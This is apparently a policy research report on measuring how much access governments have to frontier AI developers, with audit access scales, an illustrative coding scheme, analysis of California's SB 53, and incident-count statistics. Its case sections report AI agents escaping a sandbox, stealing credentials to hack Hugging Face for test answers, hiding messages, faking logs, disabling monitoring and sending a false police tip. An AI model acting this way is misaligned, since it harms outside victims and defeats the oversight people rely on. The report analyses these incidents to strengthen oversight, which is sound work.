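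*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades the confidence an audit can justify rather than the access itself. Its AI Assurance Levels rise from AAL-1, a few weeks of testing one system, through months of work with internal records and staff interviews, to AAL-4, continuous verification strong enough for an international treaty. It lists what an auditor would miss at each level, including any deliberate concealment at AAL-1 and undisclosed training runs at AAL-2. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. Its very rough estimate of the cost of an AAL-2 audit is $1 million or more, so ten would use up CAISI's entire annual appropriation.

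The labels are inconsistent across scales. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, while the AL taxonomy puts retraining on custom data in the grey box. The taxonomy also treats logits, the raw scores from which a model picks its next word, as grey-box information, but Brundage and colleagues include them at their lowest level. A coder should therefore record which methods the evaluator can use before applying a label.

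Access to staff came later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, covering internal systems, people and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Working on site does not guarantee deep access. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that they had only seven pre-agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. A single depth score would hide this mix of deep and shallow access.

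These evaluators are private, so a measure of government access also needs to record who receives their findings. Of the four options *Embedded Assessments* lists for handling serious concerns, only reporting them to a government body gives government access directly. The others are having no formal procedure, reporting to a senior employee, and reporting to an oversight body such as the board.

Goyal and colleagues also question whether deeper access is always better. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and computing capacity. For estimating a model's bias between two groups, more queries and computing capacity helped more than access to internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer, internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of internal access brought most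 of the benefit. They conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another, whereas the AL taxonomy holds that different kinds of access do not appear to substitute for each other.

The experiments don't settle the dispute for frontier testing. Two of the three used small classifiers, the third used four language models of up to 72 billion parameters, and none tested for dangerous capabilities. But they are a good reason to record query limits and computing resources as well as depth of access, because an agency with white-box access but few queries and little computing power may learn less than one with generous black-box access.

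### How much access covers

One way to score breadth is to use a grid of developers and stages. With six developers and three stages (training, internal use and release), the grid has 18 squares. If five developers let an agency test models before release and offer no other access, the agency has access to five of the six developers (83%) but only five of the 18 squares (28%). Reporting only the 83% would hide the lack of access during training and internal use.

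The coder then notes which models each square covers. Because the European computing threshold is lower than the American one, similar wording can cover many more models under the European rules. SB 53 has two tiers of developer, so the codebook must specify which tier each score applies to.

### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration that nobody has tested. It has eight items, each scored from 0 to 3.

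| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Published documents | Confidential summaries | Queries to the model, or original test records | Model internals or source code, or staff and records on site |
| Breadth | One developer | Several developers, one stage | All above a threshold, one or two stages | All above a threshold, all three stages |
| Trigger | Developer's choice | Serious harm | Also fixed dates or milestones | Also most incidents that hurt nobody |
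| Timeliness (report after a death) | No duty | No fixed limit, or over 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 72 hours |
| Legal power to demand | None | Listed items only | Anything relevant to compliance | Also unannounced inspections |
| Maximum sanction | None | Fixed fine up to $1 million | Larger fixed fine | Fine tied to revenue |
| Durability | Either side can leave at will | Notice period, or executive order | Law that can lapse or give way | Law without those limits |
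| Onward sharing | No provision | Within the same government | Also other governments or the legislature | Compulsory |

Coders use only the text in force on 1 December 2026. They score the strongest provision that applies to a large developer, assuming that any conditions for using it are met. If the terms are secret, they enter U for unknown, not 0. The table shows how two careful coders, A and B, might score SB 53, the public terms of CAISI's testing agreements and the EU rules.

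| Item | SB 53 (A / B) | CAISI agreements (A / B) | EU rules (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Breadth | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| Trigger | 2 / 2 | 0 / U | 2 / 3 |
| Timeliness | 1 / 1 | U / U | 1 / 1 |
| Legal power to demand | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| Maximum sanction | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Durability | 2 / 3 | 0 / U | 3 / 3 |
| Onward sharing | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

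The coders agree on 14 of the 24 scores. *Mining Legal Arguments* cites earlier work that traces disagreement to the coders, the guidelines or the concepts being coded. Most of the ten disagreements here come from the guidelines.

Two of the disagreements over the EU scores arise because coder A scores only the AI Act, while coder B includes the Code of Practice. The Code covers a model's whole life and requires reports of some security breaches even when nobody is hurt, so B gives higher scores for breadth and trigger. Scoring signatories and non-signatories separately would remove both disagreements.

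For CAISI, A takes "voluntary" to mean that a developer may submit what it likes and leave when it likes. B enters U because the unpublished terms might include a schedule or a notice period. B's answer follows the rule more closely. On depth, A relies on NIST's statement that developers supply models with reduced safeguards. B scores 3 because the AL taxonomy reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave CAISI details of how their safeguards were built. Those disclosures are evidence of practice, so under the rules they belong in a separate record.

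A and B disagree about Europe's power to demand information because B relies on a secondary source, while A relies on the text of Articles 91 and 92. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the source B uses, describes the powers of national market surveillance authorities, including unannounced inspections of premises, and adds that the AI Office has "similar powers" over providers of systemic-risk models. Articles 91 and 92 provide for documents and access to the model but not for entering premises.

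The scheme is flawed because two coders can score the same law differently depending on which provision they read. On onward sharing, coder A gives SB 53 a 2 because California may pass incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government. Coder B gives it a 0 because the law has no clause on sharing the internal-use summaries. Scoring each item by the strongest provision would misrepresent the law, since no confidential report under SB 53 both arrives on a schedule and comes with clear permission to share it. Coding each provision separately, as in the legislative event data, avoids this.

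The remaining disagreements reflect real uncertainty in the concepts. SB 53 might cover the training stage because incidents can occur then, or it might not because it imposes no duty to announce a training run. SB 53 can defer to a federal standard, but only after Cal OES designates one. For Europe, coders may disagree about whether national authorities count as "other governments". A codebook rule can settle how to score these cases and make the scores more reliable, but the law would still be unclear.

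Four-point scales also miss small changes. California's timeliness score would rise from 1 to 3 if the state adopted the proposed 48-hour deadline, but would stay at 1 if it cut the deadline from 15 days to eight. The dated list of widened and narrowed provisions should therefore accompany the scores. The item scores should not be combined at this stage, because a total depends on how much weight each item deserves.

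### What coding cannot reach

Coders have to leave secret terms blank, so a cut in CAISI's testing period, for example, would not change any score in its column.

Discretion is harder to score because the text sets its limits but doesn't show how it is used. An office that never uses a power to request documents gets the same score as one that uses it every week. Developers have discretion too. Even under the proposal for embedded assessments, which would provide access comparable to an employee's, a company could refuse a request if it gave a specific reason. Two agreements with identical terms would get the same score even if one company refused requests daily and the other once a year.

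Practice can also fall well short of a written standard. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to the AL taxonomy. The Centre for Law and Democracy handles this problem with a separate method for assessing how well countries implement their laws. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a second set of scores based on what officials received and when.

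## When governments learned of the 2026 incidents: evidence from cases

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside systems. These incidents can help measure whether governments found out, what information officials received, and when. For each incident, a coder needs to determine when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when and through which channel each government learned of it, and whether any law required notification. The notification lag is the time between the developer discovering the incident and a government learning of it.

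### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure this accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

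KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* retells OpenAI's account of the escape, in which the models used a previously unknown flaw in a service to spread through OpenAI's internal computers until they found one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Pho reported in the San Francisco news site Mission Local that METR, which investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack.

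The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and published a description on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this the next day. When Attorney General Rob Bonta later sued OpenAI, he stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

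In this case the victim was the first to inform the public, and victims are not one of the five access channels. Coders should record who disclosed an incident first, because an agency that learns of incidents mainly from victims' blog posts has poor access to developers, even if it learns quickly.

It is less clear when officials heard privately. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the reported statement gives no dates. OpenAI also notified the EU. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of a Politico story, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". "The start" could mean the attack, Hugging Face's post or OpenAI's announcement. The announcement on 21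 July, one day after OpenAI made the connection, sets an upper limit because any official could read about the breach from then on.

That one-day lag depends on counting from 20 July. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The breach had not happened yet, so its lag cannot be counted from May. But if a coder treats the agents' misbehaviour as one incident that began in May, the lag is 51 to 81 days.

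The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, did not establish when OpenAI knew. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. The starting date for the lag therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

### The words in SB 53 that excluded the breach

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither said which words in the law excluded the hack, but anyone can compare the facts with the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

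| Category in SB 53 | What happened | Words that excluded the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | No reported injury | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no sign of damage on the required scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
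| Loss of control of a frontier model | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception of the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Probably "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Loss of control is the clearest of the four. If its definition did not include the words "causing death or bodily injury", OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents as the likely attackers.

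The deception category is harder to apply. SB 53's exclusion covers only deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion may not apply unless the company also meant to find out whether the agents would deceive it.

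The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't define how much of an increase is material. A developer could argue that a break-in at one software company is far from a catastrophe, while a regulator could reply that hundreds of agents hiding their activity during a cyberattack are the kind of warning this category is meant to cover.

The timing may have affected how Cal OES saw the case. Snow gave the office's view on 10 August, and METR published its findings about the faked logs later that month. Because Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand records, it has to judge a borderline incident largely by what the developer chooses to reveal.

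In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, although the catastrophic-risk test still would. Incident reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

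Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. His claim is plausible because the bill did not always require actual harm.

European rules gave OpenAI more reason to report. The company signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. Counting from 20 July, a first report would have been due by 25 July. However, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says that one of the models was unreleased. Whether the AI Act covers such models is open to dispute. Without a date for OpenAI's notice to the EU, we cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

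### Incidents that surfaced later

In June 2026, OpenAI agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to cover this incident. It alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

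Australia would not have learned of the incident through any American frontier AI law. Even if the incident had met SB 53's threshold, OpenAI would have reported it to Cal OES, and the law does not list foreign governments among the bodies with which Cal OES may share reports. An indicator therefore has to specify which government's access it measures, because the government that receives a report may not be the one whose systems an agent has entered.

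Anthropic's cases occurred between May and August and involved visa applications and a false tip to the police. The company began disclosing them in late September. Unlike a hidden break-in, an application or a tip can give an official evidence on the first day. But the official has no reason to suspect an AI incident until someone explains where the document came from, so coders should start counting access from that explanation.

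Google's models breached outside systems during tests in May, which the company confirmed in September after a press report. In July, KQED had listed Google DeepMind among the developers that had disclosed no such incidents, but warned that this did not mean none had happened. By then, Google's breaches were at least seven weeks old. The press also exposed an earlier OpenAI incident. Mission Local reports that in early September Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

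| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When governments heard | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by its own account | By 21 July, from the public announcement; private notices undated | At most 1 day |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unknown | By 4 September, from the press | Unknown; at most 96–126 days after the event |
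| OpenAI agents enter the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 10–40 days |
| Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip | May to August | Unknown | From late September, from Anthropic's disclosures | Unknown |
| Google's test breaches | May | Unknown | By September, from the press and Google's confirmation | Unknown; at most 93–152 days after the event |

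The table gives ranges where dates are known only to the month. Where governments learned from public sources, it gives the latest date they could have known, because a company may have told them privately before then.

SB 53 does not appear to have required a report in any of these cases, since none involved a known injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The European rules may have covered some of them. To judge that, a coder would need to know which models were involved, whether they were on the European market, and how serious each breach was.

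The notification lag can be measured in only two of the five cases. It can't be measured for Google, for example. Google might have discovered its breaches in September and confirmed them at once, or it might have known since May, and the public dates fit both. An indicator should treat those two histories very differently.

A short lag should be read in light of what was already public. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI identified its agents, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet. The slower notice to Australia may be a better guide to how the company acts when outsiders have not noticed an incident, though one case is weak evidence of a pattern.

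### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When SB 53 did not produce a report, California used its general powers. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October, probably because Bonta announced it on 1 October. Coders should take such dates from the official record where they can.

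On 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta's suit makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe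 testing. Neither claim requires the breach to have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR story carried by KPBS, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". California says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If so, the state's inquiry gave officials a figure that had not been published.

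The figure changes meaning as people repeat it. The alleged admission concerns losses of control, but Bonta's statement referred to "80 known incidents", and his office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). IBTimes UK points out that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. A coder should record "more than 80 alleged losses of control, reported by the developer", and leave the number of attacks and victims blank.

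Bonta complains that California received a total with very little supporting information. The state said OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta's office said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

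OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the company's detailed technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

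Both sides could be partly right, since a company can publish a lot about one breach and still withhold the details of dozens of others. Lawyers often dispute how much a subpoena covers, and 47 days is not long to answer a large demand. The safest code for now is "subpoena served, response disputed". If a court accepts Bonta's account, the case will show that a government with the power to demand information can still receive little beyond what is already public.

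The penalty for the alleged conduct could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. OpenAI might lose more from the other remedies Bonta wants, which include giving up profits and changing its practices under a court order.

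California could also learn more from the lawsuit than it did from the subpoena, because in civil litigation each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can rule on refusals. However, a court may keep sensitive records from the public.

Other officials have pressed OpenAI for information. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail". Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition seeking more transparency from the company. The office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but the agents escaped from an internal test and the model was not public. The wording may just be loose drafting, but the distinction affects which law applies, because many duties depend on whether a developer has released a model.

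### Incidents that nobody has heard about

A single case can reveal a gap in a law, as the Hugging Face breach did for SB 53, or show that a channel worked at least once, as when OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal. But researchers cannot use cases to determine how often channels work, because they can study only the incidents that came to light.

Collecting cases before the slow reports arrive also makes notification lags look shorter than they are. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 June and the developers discover them all that day. They report five after 10 days and the other five after 200. An analyst who collects cases in September sees only the first five and calculates an average lag of 10 days. The true average is 105 days, which the analyst can't calculate until December.

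An analyst can reduce this bias by grouping incidents by the month in which they happened and allowing each group the same time to surface, perhaps a year, before comparing them. The incidents of May to August 2026 have had only three to seven months to surface, so more of them may still come out, with longer lags than those in the table.

Waiting does not help with incidents that never become known. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, but a victim with weaker security might not have noticed it. OpenAI would then have had no public report of an attack to compare with its logs.

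## What counts of reported incidents can show

Individual cases cannot show how often a channel works, so officials also look for totals. California's first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. Reports can rise while incidents become rarer, or the reverse, so the many readers who will take a low figure as good news and a high one as bad could be wrong.

### Four factors in every count

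The number of reports an agency receives depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them the developer detects, what share of those it judges reportable, and what share of those it files:

reports = incidents × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed

The following numbers are invented.

| | Incidents | Share detected | Share judged reportable | Share filed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
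| Year 1 | 200 | 30% | 50% | 60% | 18 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 36 |
| Year 3 | 160 | 75% | 12.5% | 80% | 12 |

Between years 1 and 2, developers install better monitoring and file more of the reports they are required to file, so reports double even though incidents fall by 40%. Before year 3, the legislature limits the reporting duty to incidents that injure someone, and reports fall by two-thirds even though incidents rise by a third. An official who saw only the last column would be wrong both times about whether incidents were rising or falling.

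Legislators made a similar cut to SB 53, but before the bill passed, so California has no earlier, broader count for comparison.

A developer that is willing to report incidents may still fail to detect them. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. A count made at the end of August would have missed it.

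The number of incidents also depends on how much people use the models. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate exposure, the opportunities for harm, separately from harm. They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of the total from 60% to about 33%.

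These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, the researchers give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the trend cannot be classified. For frontier agents, exposure might be measured in hours of autonomous work or number of test runs, but developers do not routinely publish either.

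### Evidence from aviation, medical devices and automated vehicles

Older reporting systems show how large these effects can be. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential system for American aviation, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report mistakes and close calls. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the early volume at about 400 reports a month and the 2023 average at 8,841. NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* now puts it at more than 10,000 a month.

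The fatal accident rate of American airlines fell steeply in that time, while traffic grew and reporting became a routine part of the job. The 20-fold rise in reports is mainly evidence that people trust and use the system.

Short-term changes are just as hard to interpret. In 2023, ASRS officials expected 52% more reports than in 2020, according to General Aviation News (2023), but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet in 2020. A separate programme for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). That 30% fall could mean safer flying, less flying or less reporting, and distinguishing between them would require the number of flights and some measure of crews' willingness to report.

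In the early 2000s, NASA tried to measure the gap between recorded and actual incidents by paying for telephone interviews with about 24,000 pilots about their recent flights. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the answers implied at least twice as many bird strikes, runway incursions and near mid-air collisions as other government systems had recorded. The National Research Council later found weaknesses in the survey and advised against using the public data to estimate rates for the whole aviation system. The survey is therefore better evidence that official counts missed events than of how many they missed.

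Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days. In 1986, when hospitals had no such duty, Congress's audit office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. If serious AI incidents were also less likely to be reported, a reporting system could collect many trivial reports and miss the worst events.

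The public count can also omit reports that the government holds. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let some manufacturers file summaries outside its public database. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the separate files contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA ended the programme and released the data in 2019. Before then, a surgeon who searched the public database would have badly underestimated the problem.

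Late reports also distort recent totals. A 2025 study in the *BMJ* of about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 found that roughly 71% arrived within 30 days and about 9% took more than six months.

Reporting thresholds can change, as they did for automated vehicles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. The agency relaxed the rules in June 2025. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away, and a minor crash involving a self-driving vehicle has to be reported only if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The new rules therefore explain part of any fall in reports after that date.

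Analysts can partly correct for this break. Crash reports record whether a vehicle needed towing and whether an airbag deployed, so an analyst can remove the tow-only crashes from the older data before comparing it with the newer data. The $1,000 limit is harder to apply to the older data because a report from 2022 may not show the cost of the damage.

Detection varies among carmakers too. In NHTSA's first release, covering about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars with this technology on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker whose cars don't send this data may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies.

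No comprehensive study shows how many automated-vehicle crashes go unreported, but enforcement has exposed some failures. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its reports that a vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. In 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Ordinary crash statistics are also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that damage only property, and about a third of those that cause injury, are never reported to the police. Comparing the two sources without adjusting for these missing crashes would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

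### What a zero from California would mean

Cal OES may well report zero incidents, or very few. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. A count of zero could therefore mean that no company met the thresholds, that companies were not complying, or several other things.

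| Explanation of a low count | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few serious incidents happened | Few near misses as well, despite heavy use of the models |
| Developers did not detect the incidents | Victims or journalists often found out first, or discovery came long after the event |
| The definition excluded what developers detected | Many near misses, and many incidents just below the injury threshold |
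| Developers did not file | Few developers filing, or incidents that appear only in another government's files |
| Reports went elsewhere or await review | Urgent warnings sent to other authorities, or more reports received than reviewed |

The definition is the most likely explanation for 2026, at least in part. OpenAI allegedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and none of the publicly known incidents clearly met SB 53's threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, predicted that most incidents would go unreported under the existing state laws. They consider the deception category circular because a company may need to investigate an event to establish that it qualifies, but reports are meant to produce that information.

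A positive count would not by itself show that developers had filed reports. Members of the public can also submit incidents to Cal OES, and CalMatters reports that the annual summary will cover these along with the developers' own. The State of California's register also describes the summary as covering incidents the office has "reviewed", so a backlog would lower the count. Cal OES could avoid both problems by publishing the numbers of incidents received and reviewed, separately for developers and the public.

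The number of developers filing reports matters as much as the number of reports. Ten reports from five developers suggest that the reporting duty is working broadly, but if all ten came from one developer, it may be the only one with good monitoring or cautious lawyers. Cal OES could publish the number of developers filing without naming them.

Counts would show more if they were broken down by severity. A working safety system usually catches many small failures for each serious one. If an agency received three reports of deaths and none of near misses under a law that covered both, the most likely explanation would be that smaller failures were going undetected or unreported.

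Small totals also vary by chance. Suppose every developer reports perfectly and incidents happen independently at an average rate of three a year. The probability of a year with none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a single zero is weak evidence against any rate below about three a year. Now suppose California counts two incidents in one year and five in the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least five of those seven incidents would still fall in the second year about 23% of the time.

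Three publicly known incidents involving OpenAI offer a small test of whether developers report incidents to EU authorities. OpenAI notified them of the Hugging Face breach. It did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian portal breach to the AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI therefore reported one or two of the three. LawAI attributes the incomplete reporting at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. If so, clearer guidance might help more than a larger fine.

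### What public databases add

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors check them. The database had 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted two years later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

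The two totals differ so much mainly because the collectors work differently. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can become another entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD data for 2025 that matched their question on chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

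Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. If several of them lost interest, the count could fall even if incidents were just as frequent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes two opposing biases. Public excitement about AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering failures once they seem routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect.

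News coverage also favours familiar companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell investors, and notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking developers. In the paper's data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. This could reflect OpenAI's conduct, its huge number of users or the attention it gets from reporters.

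Researchers can partly correct for this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides counts by estimates of use, adjusts recent months for incidents that have not yet been reported, and uses Google search trends to separate bursts of attention from changes in risk. These corrections work better for consumer chatbots than for internal models, because the public does not search for systems it does not know about.

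For an indicator of government access, the databases are most useful as an outside check. They provide a minimum number of known incidents, and a researcher can ask whether the developer had already told officials about each one. If the press revealed six incidents that met the legal definition and Cal OES held reports on only two of them, at least four would be missing from its records, even though neither count was complete.

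### Estimating what neither list contains

Two incomplete lists can sometimes yield an estimate of the incidents missing from both. Suppose an agency has 40 reports for a year, and journalists have independently documented 30 incidents that met the same definition. Twelve incidents appear on both lists. The agency therefore heard about 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If it also heard about 40% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

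estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the lists contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither. Biologists use this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many animals in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to disease records.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. If developers publicly announced whatever they reported to the agency, journalists would report many of the same incidents. With 20 on both lists, the estimate would fall to 60. If journalists worked mainly from leaks about incidents that developers had hidden, the overlap might be only five, and the estimate would rise to 240.

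The same problem arises when some incidents are more visible than others, even if nobody copies from anyone else's list. In this example, each list captures 80% of dramatic incidents and 10% of quiet ones.

| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 50 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Quiet incidents | 200 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| All incidents together | 250 | 60 | 34 | 106 |

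Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, while combining them misses more than half the incidents. But separate groups soon become too small for reliable estimates. If an analyst overlooked one of the two matches in the quiet group, its estimate would double to 400.

The AIID and the OECD monitor are a poor pair for this purpose because both depend heavily on the news, so the estimate would probably be too low. Matching incidents across databases is also difficult. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which used three public databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the databases may record related events separately.

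A government's confidential file and a public list would be a better pair, but outsiders cannot match them if the government publishes only anonymous totals. Cal OES could match them and publish three numbers: incidents in its file, qualifying incidents on the public list, and incidents in both. In the first years there may be no overlap, and the formula would then give no estimate because it would divide by zero. An indicator should include the estimate only when the lists are large enough to support it, and always with a range.

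### The case for reporting near misses

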